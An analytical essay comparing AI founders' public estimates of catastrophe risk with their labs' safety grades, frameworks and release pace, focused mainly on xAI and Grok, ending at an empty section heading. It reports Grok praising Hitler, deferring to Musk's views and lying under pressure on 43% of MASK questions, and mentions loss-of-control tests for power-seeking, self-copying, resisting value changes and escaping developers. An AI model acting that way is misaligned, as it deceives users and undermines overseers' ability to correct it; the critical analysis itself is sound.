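# Gaps between AI founders' stated catastrophe risk and their labs' safety conduct

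## Founder imprinting and what counts as a gap between words and conduct

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and runs it, have given similar odds that advanced AI will end in disaster. But outside experts who grade AI companies on safety rank Anthropic near the top and xAI near the bottom.

Founders of two other leading labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also publicly warned that AI could kill or disempower humanity. All four companies keep building more capable models. Their safety practices differ in how thoroughly they test a model before release, what safeguards they add, who can stop a launch and how much they tell the public. A founder's stated catastrophe risk is the probability or severity they publicly assign to such a catastrophe. People in the field call a numerical probability p(doom).

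One might expect a founder who fears an AI catastrophe to build a careful company. Scholars of organisations have a theory, founder imprinting, that would explain why. They also have a theory, decoupling, of why organisations so often say one thing and do another.

### Imprinting

The idea of imprinting goes back to a 1965 essay by the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, "Social Structure and Organizations". Stinchcombe noticed that organisations of a given type tend to appear in bursts, and that those from the same burst still resemble each other long afterwards. Builders, for example, still divide the work among separate crafts, each with its own training and often its own union, a pattern that predates the factory age. Founders have to use the labour, law, money and habits of their day. The pattern survives partly because it still suits the work and partly because tradition and vested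 interests protect it. Stinchcombe was writing about eras, though, and individual founders play only a small part in his argument.

In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research that followed and gave the idea a stricter definition. During a short period when an organisation is unusually open to influence, it takes on features of its surroundings, and it keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a good deal. Founding is the obvious such period, but Marquis and Tilcsik allow for later ones. The influences can include founders as well as the economy, technology and institutions of the time. A young company's resemblance to its founders is not enough to show imprinting, because the features must also last.

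### The Stanford study of founders

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the natural source of evidence about founders themselves. James Baron and Michael Hannan began this study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994. The team identified 676 firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports on the first 100 that agreed to take part, out of 250 approached. Later recruiting brought the sample to more than 170 firms.

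Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organisational model or blueprint in mind. They asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. Roughly two-thirds of the first hundred founders could describe some kind of blueprint. One of the others thought that models were a cause of start-up failure, and that a company should succeed first and work out its model later.

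The answers differed on three points: what would keep employees at the firm, what the founder looked for in a recruit, and how the firm would control the work. The categories allow 36 combinations, but many of the answers fell into a few of them. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) distinguished five basic models. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) used the same five and counted the founders who held each in the 156 firms with full interviews.

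| Founder's model | What keeps people | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | Emotional attachment to the firm | People who fit in | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 |
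| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 |
| None of the five | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 |

The largest group, 45 per cent of the firms, fits none of the models exactly, which suggests that not every founder had a vision.

Baron and colleagues concluded that the founders' blueprints were "not merely rhetoric". They worked at first with four models, including the "factory", which combined monetary rewards with close supervision. When they looked at how quickly 69 firms adopted 25 personnel policies and documents, the founder's model made a statistically significant difference for 18 of the 25, after allowing for the firm's size, age and industry. Star firms were quicker than factory firms to grant stock options and to have staff sign intellectual property agreements, which makes sense for a company that depends on a few brilliant people. Commitment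 firms were quicker to run background checks on recruits and to hold regular social events.

I would be wrong to call every one of these effects robust.

One of them weakened when the researchers accounted for the founder's business strategy. Firms with a star, engineering or commitment model hired their first full-time personnel manager at eight or more times the rate of factory firms, but with strategy included the difference was no longer statistically significant. Baron and colleagues also warned that their information came from founders and managers, whose accounts might not match what employees experienced. For example, a firm could have an orientation programme on file that did very little for new recruits.

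About half of the founders' blueprints lasted, in firms whose typical age was about six years when Hannan and colleagues first visited. In 94 of the 156 firms (60 per cent), the founder and the later chief executive described the same type of model, but 48 of those 94 belonged to none of the five types at either date. Of the 86 firms that began with one of the five, 46 (53 per cent) still had it. The researchers also report that 49 per cent of firms had moved away from the founder's blueprint, though that figure probably includes firms that went from one unclassified mixture to another.

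Changing the blueprint seems to harm a firm. In the 101 firms with usable data on staff turnover, Baron and colleagues found that more employees left where the blueprint had changed, and the extra departures seemed to come mostly from the longest-serving staff. Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the hazard of failure, meaning the rate at which surviving firms fail at any given moment. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the blueprint had no appreciable effect. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, monthly growth in market value was about 5 per cent lower where the blueprint had changed, though the change had no significant effect on whether a firm went public.

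A shortage of money might have led firms both to change how they managed employees and to fail. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's (2007) summary of the research, Hannan remarked that firms often made such changes to cut costs, and founders described pressure from investors during a financial squeeze. Hannan and colleagues partly address this problem. They measured the change before the failures occurred, controlled for revenue, and found no consistent trigger for the changes in their interviews. Some doubt remains because there were only 28 failures.

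### A blueprint is not a forecast

The harder problem for AI companies is that the Stanford models consist of ideas about how to run a company: whom to hire, how to keep them, and how to supervise them. They contain no forecasts of outside dangers. Evidence that founders' beliefs about management last, such as the belief that engineers work best without a boss, is not evidence that a founder's belief in a one in five chance of an AI catastrophe will last, because the two are different kinds of belief.

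An employment model can also last because it determines who joins the company. Hannan and colleagues argue that those people come to see the model as part of what the company is and resent anyone who tries to change it. A founder's stated probability of catastrophe has no such support unless the founder makes it part of how the company is run, for example by recruiting people who share the worry or giving a safety team the authority to block a launch. It might then persist for the same reasons that employment models do. If the founder repeats the number in interviews but otherwise hires and promotes like everyone else, it is hard to see what would make the worry last.

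### Imprint or instruction?

Musk and Amodei still lead their companies. When a lab does what its founder currently wants, the founder's current leadership is the simplest explanation, and imprinting isn't needed. Imprinting is a claim about what happens after a founder leaves, loses control or changes their mind, or after competitors and owners start to push the company in another direction.

The Stanford data suggest that the distinction matters a good deal. Baron and colleagues found no change on any of the three dimensions in 64.3 per cent of firms where a founder was still chief executive, compared with 23.6 per cent of firms where someone else had taken over. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a founder still in charge could have answered questions about both the past and the present. Even so, much of what looks like an imprint in a founder-led company may be the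 founder's continuing influence.

Some founders' blueprints last after the founders stop running the firm. Of the 60 firms in which Hannan and colleagues recorded an outsider as chief executive, 18 had kept the original model. These 18 are better evidence of imprinting than companies whose founders never left. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, by De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, also studies a case without its founders, a social venture they left soon after starting it, so their continuing orders could not explain whatever survived.

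If a founder who is still at the lab voices great fear but the lab takes few precautions, an imprint that has faded with time cannot explain the mismatch, because the founder has at least some power to correct it.

### Four links between a belief and a working day

To say that a lab's conduct contradicts its founder's fears, one has to trace those fears from private belief to public statement, then to formal policy, and finally to daily practice. Something can go wrong at each of these four stages, as the example of an imaginary lab shows.

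A lab's founder might sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, but think about it only when an interviewer asks and never when she signs the research budget. She is not lying, but her belief has no effect on the company.

A founder's public estimate of the risk can differ from what she believes. She might privately put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent but say 20 per cent on stage, because investors take more interest in a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world.

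Formal policy also involves lawyers, product managers and a board. The most relevant policy here is the lab's safety framework, which is its published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. In the imaginary lab, the founder puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent in every interview, while the framework lists half a dozen dangerous capabilities but no test result that would delay a release.

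A gap can arise in daily practice even when a lab's safety framework is good. Suppose the framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every launch. After a rival announces a release date, the lab gives testers three days and releases its model on schedule.

Outsiders can see some of these links more easily than others. Anyone can compare an interview with a published framework, but finding out whether the testers had their two weeks requires an audit, a leak or a candid disclosure from the company. Outsiders cannot inspect a founder's private beliefs. A comparison between words and conduct therefore has to begin with the public statement, and a charge of insincerity needs separate evidence, such as private messages that contradict that statement.

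People also disagree about how much caution a 20 per cent risk calls for. Some would stop altogether, while others would add a few more months of testing, so it is hard to say that any single lab falls short of its founder's words. Comparing labs whose founders give similar odds partly avoids this problem, because a large difference in conduct then needs some explanation other than the odds.

### Decoupling

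Gaps between policy and practice are far older than AI. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard account in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because other people expect a proper organisation to have them. Conforming brings legitimacy, which brings money, staff and tolerance. But the expected procedures may interfere with the work or conflict with one another. An organisation would lose support if it abandoned them and produce less if it followed them strictly, so it keeps them officially but does not hold the work to them. Managers avoid inspecting too closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

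Decoupling might occur at an AI lab because governments, customers and prospective employees expect a serious lab to have a safety framework, which gives the lab a reason to publish one whether or not anybody intends to follow it. Decoupling means a lasting separation, however, so one rushed launch is only a lapse. It would count as decoupling if testers got three days before every launch, because the two-week rule would then be only for show.

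Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, criticised this common understanding of decoupling as too narrow. An organisation's failure to carry out its policies is usually called policy–practice decoupling. They drew attention to a second form, usually called means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation faithfully carries out policies that miss their aim. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, describe the policy–practice form as the "classic" notion.

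Means–ends decoupling is the less familiar of the two and perhaps the more troubling for AI. Suppose the imaginary lab honours its two weeks of testing before every launch. The testers check whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent when someone asks in English. The model refuses and the lab publishes the result, but the same model answers when someone asks in another language. The founder was sincere, the policy matched her words and the staff followed it, so all four links held, but the tests still missed the danger.

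This kind of failure is common where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, trace its effects and measure the results. Catastrophic risk from AI is an extreme case because nobody can count the disasters a precaution has prevented. An outside grader can check much more easily whether a lab ran its tests than whether the tests made anyone safer. Research on corporate social responsibility has met the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for researchers to study what companies' programmes do for the environment and society, as well as whether companies carry them out.

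A gap between policy and practice also does not prove bad faith. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the response was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without a plan. Similarly, a lab may skip its promised tests because its chief executive ordered staff to skip them, or because it doubled in size within a year and nobody decided whose job the tests were. These cases look alike from outside, so distinguishing them requires evidence about who decided what.

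## How stated risk, safety practice and release pace are measured

Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20 per cent, and Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The estimates are similar, but they may refer to different events.

### What the percentages refer to

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Axios notes that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Musk's own warnings describe different events. In 2023 he told US senators there was some chance, "above zero", that AI would kill everyone. At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad". AI could go bad in many ways without killing anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes both statements in its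 collection of company leaders' public warnings.

Two founders with the same beliefs can state different risks if they are asked different questions. Suppose both see a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a further 15 per cent chance that people survive but permanently lose control. If one is asked about extinction and the other about AI going wrong, the first may say "5 per cent" and the second "20 per cent", which makes the second sound four times as worried.

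The figures also come without a time span. If the risk is the same every year, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 2.2 per cent a year, while the same chance over a century is about 0.2 per cent a year. The speaker's assumptions are usually unclear too. Someone might see a 50 per cent chance that anybody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. That person could honestly answer 20 per cent, which allows for the chance that nobody builds it, or 40 per cent, which assumes somebody does.

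Retelling may make the numbers even less precise. Musk said 10 to 20 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while Axios reports "around 20%". For Amodei, Axios gives a range with 25 per cent at the top, while the Future of Life Institute reports roughly 25 per cent. Both men may instead have given different answers on different occasions, but a reader who sees only the short versions can't tell which happened.

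Founders give their estimates of catastrophe risk in interviews and on stage, usually without showing how they reached them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "just giving you their gut feeling." Experts' views vary widely, which is consistent with his description. Axios reports an estimate of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

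So the numbers aren't enough to tell whether Musk or Amodei is more worried, but they do support the claim that both men publicly treat catastrophe as a serious possibility. The institute's collection has warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but no percentages from either.

A statement signed by several founders allows a better comparison, because they have all agreed to the same words. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Among xAI's founders, the Future of Life Institute lists Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu as signatories, but not Musk.

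### How the AI Safety Index works

Several groups grade what the companies do. One of the broadest attempts is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition (Summer 2026) came out in July 2026.

The institute chose nine companies, mostly by their models' positions on the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April 2026 and by their continued investment in advanced AI. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific practices or results, such as whether outside experts test a model before release or how well the model resists harmful requests.

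The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety is the domain closest to the founders' stated fears. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

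The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026 and comes mainly from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. The institute also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April. Seven reviewers from universities and non-profits read the evidence and used written scales to give each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. In information sharing, for example, an A requires detailed, verifiable disclosures and public support for stronger safety standards, while an F means a company withholds or distorts safety information.

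The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, with intermediate values for plus and minus grades. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count as much together as the ten on information sharing.

The table shows the summer scores beside those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

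| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Change | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | F |
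| xAI | F | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | 0.33 | n/a | F |

The report's table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but the text beneath it gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28. The C is probably right, since a C+ begins at 2.3. OpenAI had a C+ in the winter with 2.31, so the change of grade reflects a drop of only 0.03 points.

Small changes in grades mean very little when a handful of people assign them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed roughly where they were. xAI lost about half a point and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose to fourth. DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI.

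On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website listed the summer edition among its recent projects and no later edition. A day earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presented a similarly named index, but it measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on that index without a whistleblowing policy or a plan for controlling more capable systems.

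### How far to trust the grades

The most serious weakness of the Future of Life Institute's index is that it depends on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Its staff can't verify what companies report and have to assume that official accounts are true. The index also omits some important precautions. For example, the reviewers don't grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

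This matters most for xAI, which did not return the summer survey, its first failure to do so since the index began. Five companies answered, including the other three labs. Five also answered the winter edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and answers to its questions on whistleblowing and outside testing are used as evidence in other domains.

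The missing survey could therefore explain part of xAI's fall. Between the two editions, xAI's information-sharing grade dropped from C to D and its governance grade from D to F. But losing a full point in one domain lowers the overall score by only 0.17, so the missing survey would have to have hurt xAI in several domains to account for the whole 0.52-point drop. A completed survey would have done little for xAI's grade in current harms, which was F in both editions, because the evidence there comes largely from outside benchmarks and documented incidents. Z.ai returned the survey and still fell to a D-.

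The weighting of the indicators also adds doubt, because each reviewer decides how much an indicator matters within a domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers agreed about xAI or whether one or two very low marks pulled down its average. xAI scored 0.65 points, 0.05 short of a D-. The difference between xAI and Anthropic, at 2.01 points, is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's judgment.

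The institute also chose the reviewers and campaigns on the subject it grades. When the summer edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute promoted. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

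A pessimistic publisher might well give every company low grades. It is less clear how pessimism would lead it to grade Anthropic and xAI differently, because the leaders of both companies declined to sign the statement. Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, but it still gave xAI a failing grade.

The index is awkward for comparing leaders' words with their companies' conduct because its overall score includes both. Another indicator covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders warn about catastrophic risk, so Musk's warnings count slightly in xAI's favour and Amodei's in Anthropic's. The effect is probably small, since this indicator would make up a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally. A grade for xAI's conduct alone would be, if anything, a little lower.

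### What the labs promise in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion when it doesn't mention the practice and 100 per cent when it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

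The criteria cover four stages of managing a risk, each with a quarter of the total weight. A company first has to identify the risk, then analyse it and decide how much is acceptable, then treat it with safeguards. The fourth stage, governance, covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

| Lab | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
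| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Every score is low, partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score only 54 per cent.

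xAI's written safety framework is much closer to Google DeepMind's than the index grades suggest. The two score the same for identifying and analysing risks, and xAI is slightly ahead on governance. The large difference is in risk treatment, where xAI's 5 per cent is the lowest score of the twelve. Its framework has very little on the safeguards xAI would use against the dangers it describes.

xAI even did well on some criteria for company culture. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50 per cent for "tone from the top", meaning leaders' commitment to managing risk, where Google DeepMind got 10 per cent. xAI earned the mark because its framework states that the company takes safety seriously and warns that people could lose control of advanced AI. It got another 50 per cent for risk culture, largely because the framework says that xAI may survey employees about important future developments in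 AI. The researchers did not check whether xAI had ever run such a survey, since they were grading the document.

A founder who talks readily about catastrophe can easily score well on tone. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share test results. A careful company could also score too low, because it might do more than it writes down.

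The scores are also out of date for Anthropic. They refer to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The evaluation isn't fully independent of the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's list of indicators for the safety-framework domain. Both assessments rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the four labs.

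### Counting releases

None of the index's 37 indicators measures how fast a company releases new models, so a lab could speed up and keep its grade. Release dates give a rough measure of pace. The table covers the first seven months of 2026 and includes the flagship models that the Future of Life Institute graded or discussed, as well as later ones that *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported. The labs have released newer models since.

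| Lab | Model | Date in 2026 | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (security assessment) | Restricted |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | By 3 June | General |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | General, then suspended by government order within days; restrictions later lifted |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | By 3 June | General |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 26 June, then 9 July | Preview for trusted partners, then general |
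| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By 3 June | General |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | By 21 July | General |

The rows give a minimum for each lab, so they can't show which was fastest, but they do show that Anthropic, which had the best safety grade, was releasing powerful models in quick succession. The grades also soon went out of date. Within seven weeks of the index's cut-off on 3 June, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all released a newer model than the one in the grading sheets. For xAI, the reviewers had assessed Grok 4.1, from November 2025.

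Even a complete list of releases would be a crude measure of pace, because new versions may differ widely in how much they improve on the last, and companies number their models as they please. Release dates also don't show who caused a delay. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public for 13 days, but Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government had asked for the limited preview, so it would be a mistake to count those days as evidence of OpenAI's caution.

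A lab's staff may use a model for weeks before its public launch, including to develop its successor. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Labs seldom publish the date they finished training a model, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it was tested for months or a few days before launch.

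## Elon Musk's warnings and xAI's safety record

Musk was warning about AI nine years before he founded xAI. In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared the technology to the demon in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it, but fails.

Pastis (2023) collected some of Musk's later warnings in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* In 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said that car accidents, faulty drugs and bad food harm particular people, while AI could harm society as a whole, and he asked for regulation. That August he tweeted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", and in September he tweeted that competition between countries for the best AI was the most likely cause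 of a third world war. In 2023 he called for a pause in AI development, and a few months later he launched xAI.

Musk gave his 10 to 20 per cent estimate at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024. He said AI was "most likely going to be great" but also called it "a significant existential threat". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reports that Musk expected AI to do anything a human can within a year or two, and to match all humans combined about three years after that, so by late 2029 at the latest. Given that timetable, Musk can't justify putting off precautions on the grounds that the danger is decades away.

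Musk's warnings have not softened as xAI has grown. In early 2025 he put the chance of annihilation by AI at 20 per cent, and in September 2026 he called the danger "very significant".

### Truth-seeking as a theory of safety

In April 2023, three months before xAI's launch, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build an AI that seeks the truth and tries to understand the universe. He reasoned that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe people out because people are an interesting part of the universe. He also complained that other labs were training their models to be politically correct, which he considered untruthful.

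Musk was still using the phrase "maximally truth-seeking" in July 2026 to advertise the newly released Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and it also appears in xAI's official mission.

Musk's theory is that an AI trained to seek truth will be curious about people and will therefore want to keep them alive and well. Either step could fail. An AI might understand the world perfectly and still care about nothing that people care about. It might also find people interesting and treat them badly, as biologists harm laboratory mice in the course of studying them.

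Truth-seeking protects even less against misuse, because a correct answer about how to make a virus spread more easily is far more dangerous than a wrong one.

The theory is compatible with refusals, since Musk objects to training a model to assert what it has reason to disbelieve. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has said nothing false, and a filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model doesn't make the model less honest. Still, the theory gives a company no particular reason to build filters, and it makes a refusal look like the evasiveness Musk dislikes in his competitors. xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions other systems reject.

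But a lab that believes honesty keeps an AI safe should test honesty thoroughly and tolerate very little lying. xAI has published enough for readers to judge it by its own standard as well as by other people's.

### A draft for future models

xAI's website at the July 2023 launch had little on it besides a list of people and a goal, to "understand the true nature of the universe". It did name Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Hendrycks's organisation had published the statement on extinction risk only weeks earlier, so this was a meaningful choice. An adviser can have a lot of influence, but the role carries no obvious power to stop a launch.

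In May 2024 xAI and other labs signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to disclose what their models could do and to be open about their risk assessments.

xAI's first written policy, the *RMF Draft* (2025), is dated 10 February 2025, and the company issued another copy ten days later. In that copy, xAI (2025) proposed tests for two kinds of risk: malicious use, such as help with a biological weapon, and loss of control. The loss-of-control tests would measure how often a model lies under pressure, whether it appears to seek power or copies of itself, and whether it resists changes to its values. Most of the limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside them.

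xAI wrote that the draft would apply only to models "not currently in development". That exclusion turned out to be a large one. According to a later disclosure by the company, Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024, so the draft did not cover xAI's next flagship model. xAI also promised an updated policy within three months. It took six, and Grok 4 came out in the meantime.

### Grok 4 and "MechaHitler"

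In early July 2025, Grok began praising Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced". According to Edser's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, Musk said this happened because Grok had been too eager to please and users had manipulated it with their prompts. Earlier, Grok had kept bringing up South African racial politics, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorised modification" to its instructions.

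xAI released Grok 4 that same month without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their cards, but most leading labs had provided at least some safety information for their most powerful models. xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but his questions were reasonable. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, so outsiders could not verify this.

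Grok 4 soon had two problems of its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found a viral joke about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its view on a political subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company fixed both problems by changing the model's instructions and published the new wording.

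xAI's chatbot searched for its owner's opinions, which was odd for an AI meant to seek the truth. This put nobody's life in danger, but it suggests that xAI either missed an easily found behaviour before launch or saw it and launched anyway.

### What the August 2025 documents contain

On 20 August 2025, more than a month after releasing Grok 4 in July, xAI published a final framework and a card for the model. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names biology as the area of highest concern because the model's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

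The table compares Grok 4's scores with the example limits in the February draft. The tests cover virology, errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge and hacking exercises. In the last column, the first score is for the version businesses build into their own software, and the second is for the consumer version.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Human experts | Grok 4 without safeguards |
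|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% | 60% / 71% |
| BioLP-bench (laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% | 47% / 44% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | not given | 87% / 88% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity) | 50% | not given | 79% / not tested |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 30% | not given | 43% / not tested |

xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards to measure what the model knew. The scores show that it had the knowledge being tested, so its safety depended on those safeguards. They don't show that xAI broke its own rules, because the limits were examples in a draft that did not cover Grok 4, and they seem to apply to a model with its safeguards on.

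In its own tests, xAI gave Grok 4 thousands of criminal requests in six languages, and the model answered almost none, even when a request included a trick meant to defeat its refusals. It was less reliable when it could use software tools, completing 14 per cent of a set of harmful tasks. xAI had also added filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons.

However, xAI tested the versions "now available" in August, so the card doesn't show whether people who used Grok 4 in July had the same protection. This is the main problem with publishing it late.

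The final framework, which xAI (2025) released on the same day, has two numerical limits. The first covers biology and chemistry. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a set of harmless and restricted questions, and a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. A limit on the average answer rate is weak protection against a persistent user, who can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, that user would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter may block the same question every time, and a model may do much better than the limit requires.

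The second limit bears on Musk's theory. MASK, a test of 1,000 questions, measures whether a model lies under pressure. It compares the model's answer in a situation where a lie would be useful with its answer when asked separately what it believes. Under xAI's framework, a model should lie on fewer than half of the questions.

xAI's 50 per cent limit allows a lot of lying, since a model could contradict its own beliefs on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. Grok 4 contradicted its beliefs on 43 per cent, and xAI's main remedy was to add an instruction telling it to be honest. The 50 per cent figure had appeared as an example in the February draft, and xAI kept it. It is hard to see what reasoning about safety would lead to that number, especially at a company whose founder expects honesty to protect humanity.

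*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned AI, and that the framework as a whole reduces risk very little. The first criticism may go too far. A MASK score is useful because a model that lies readily under pressure would be hard to supervise. But a low score would not show that a model has no dangerous aims, and xAI set no limit on any other measure of loss-of-control risk.

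The draft was stronger in several places. xAI dropped the proposed tests for power-seeking and for resistance to changes in a model's values. It also removed a sentence under which safeguards counted as adequate only if the model stayed within the stated limits. In February xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent catastrophe and "would" shut down a system that made one more likely, but by August it had changed both commitments to "may".

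One passage in xAI's policy is particularly hard to reconcile with Musk's speeches. "Exact scenarios of loss of control risks are speculative and difficult to precisely specify", xAI wrote, giving as an example the "speculation" that a superintelligent AI might escape its developers. xAI is right that nobody can describe in advance exactly how such an escape would happen. But Musk had been asking governments to take the possibility seriously since 2017, and the wording of his own company's policy suggests a reluctance to discuss it.

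### Later frameworks

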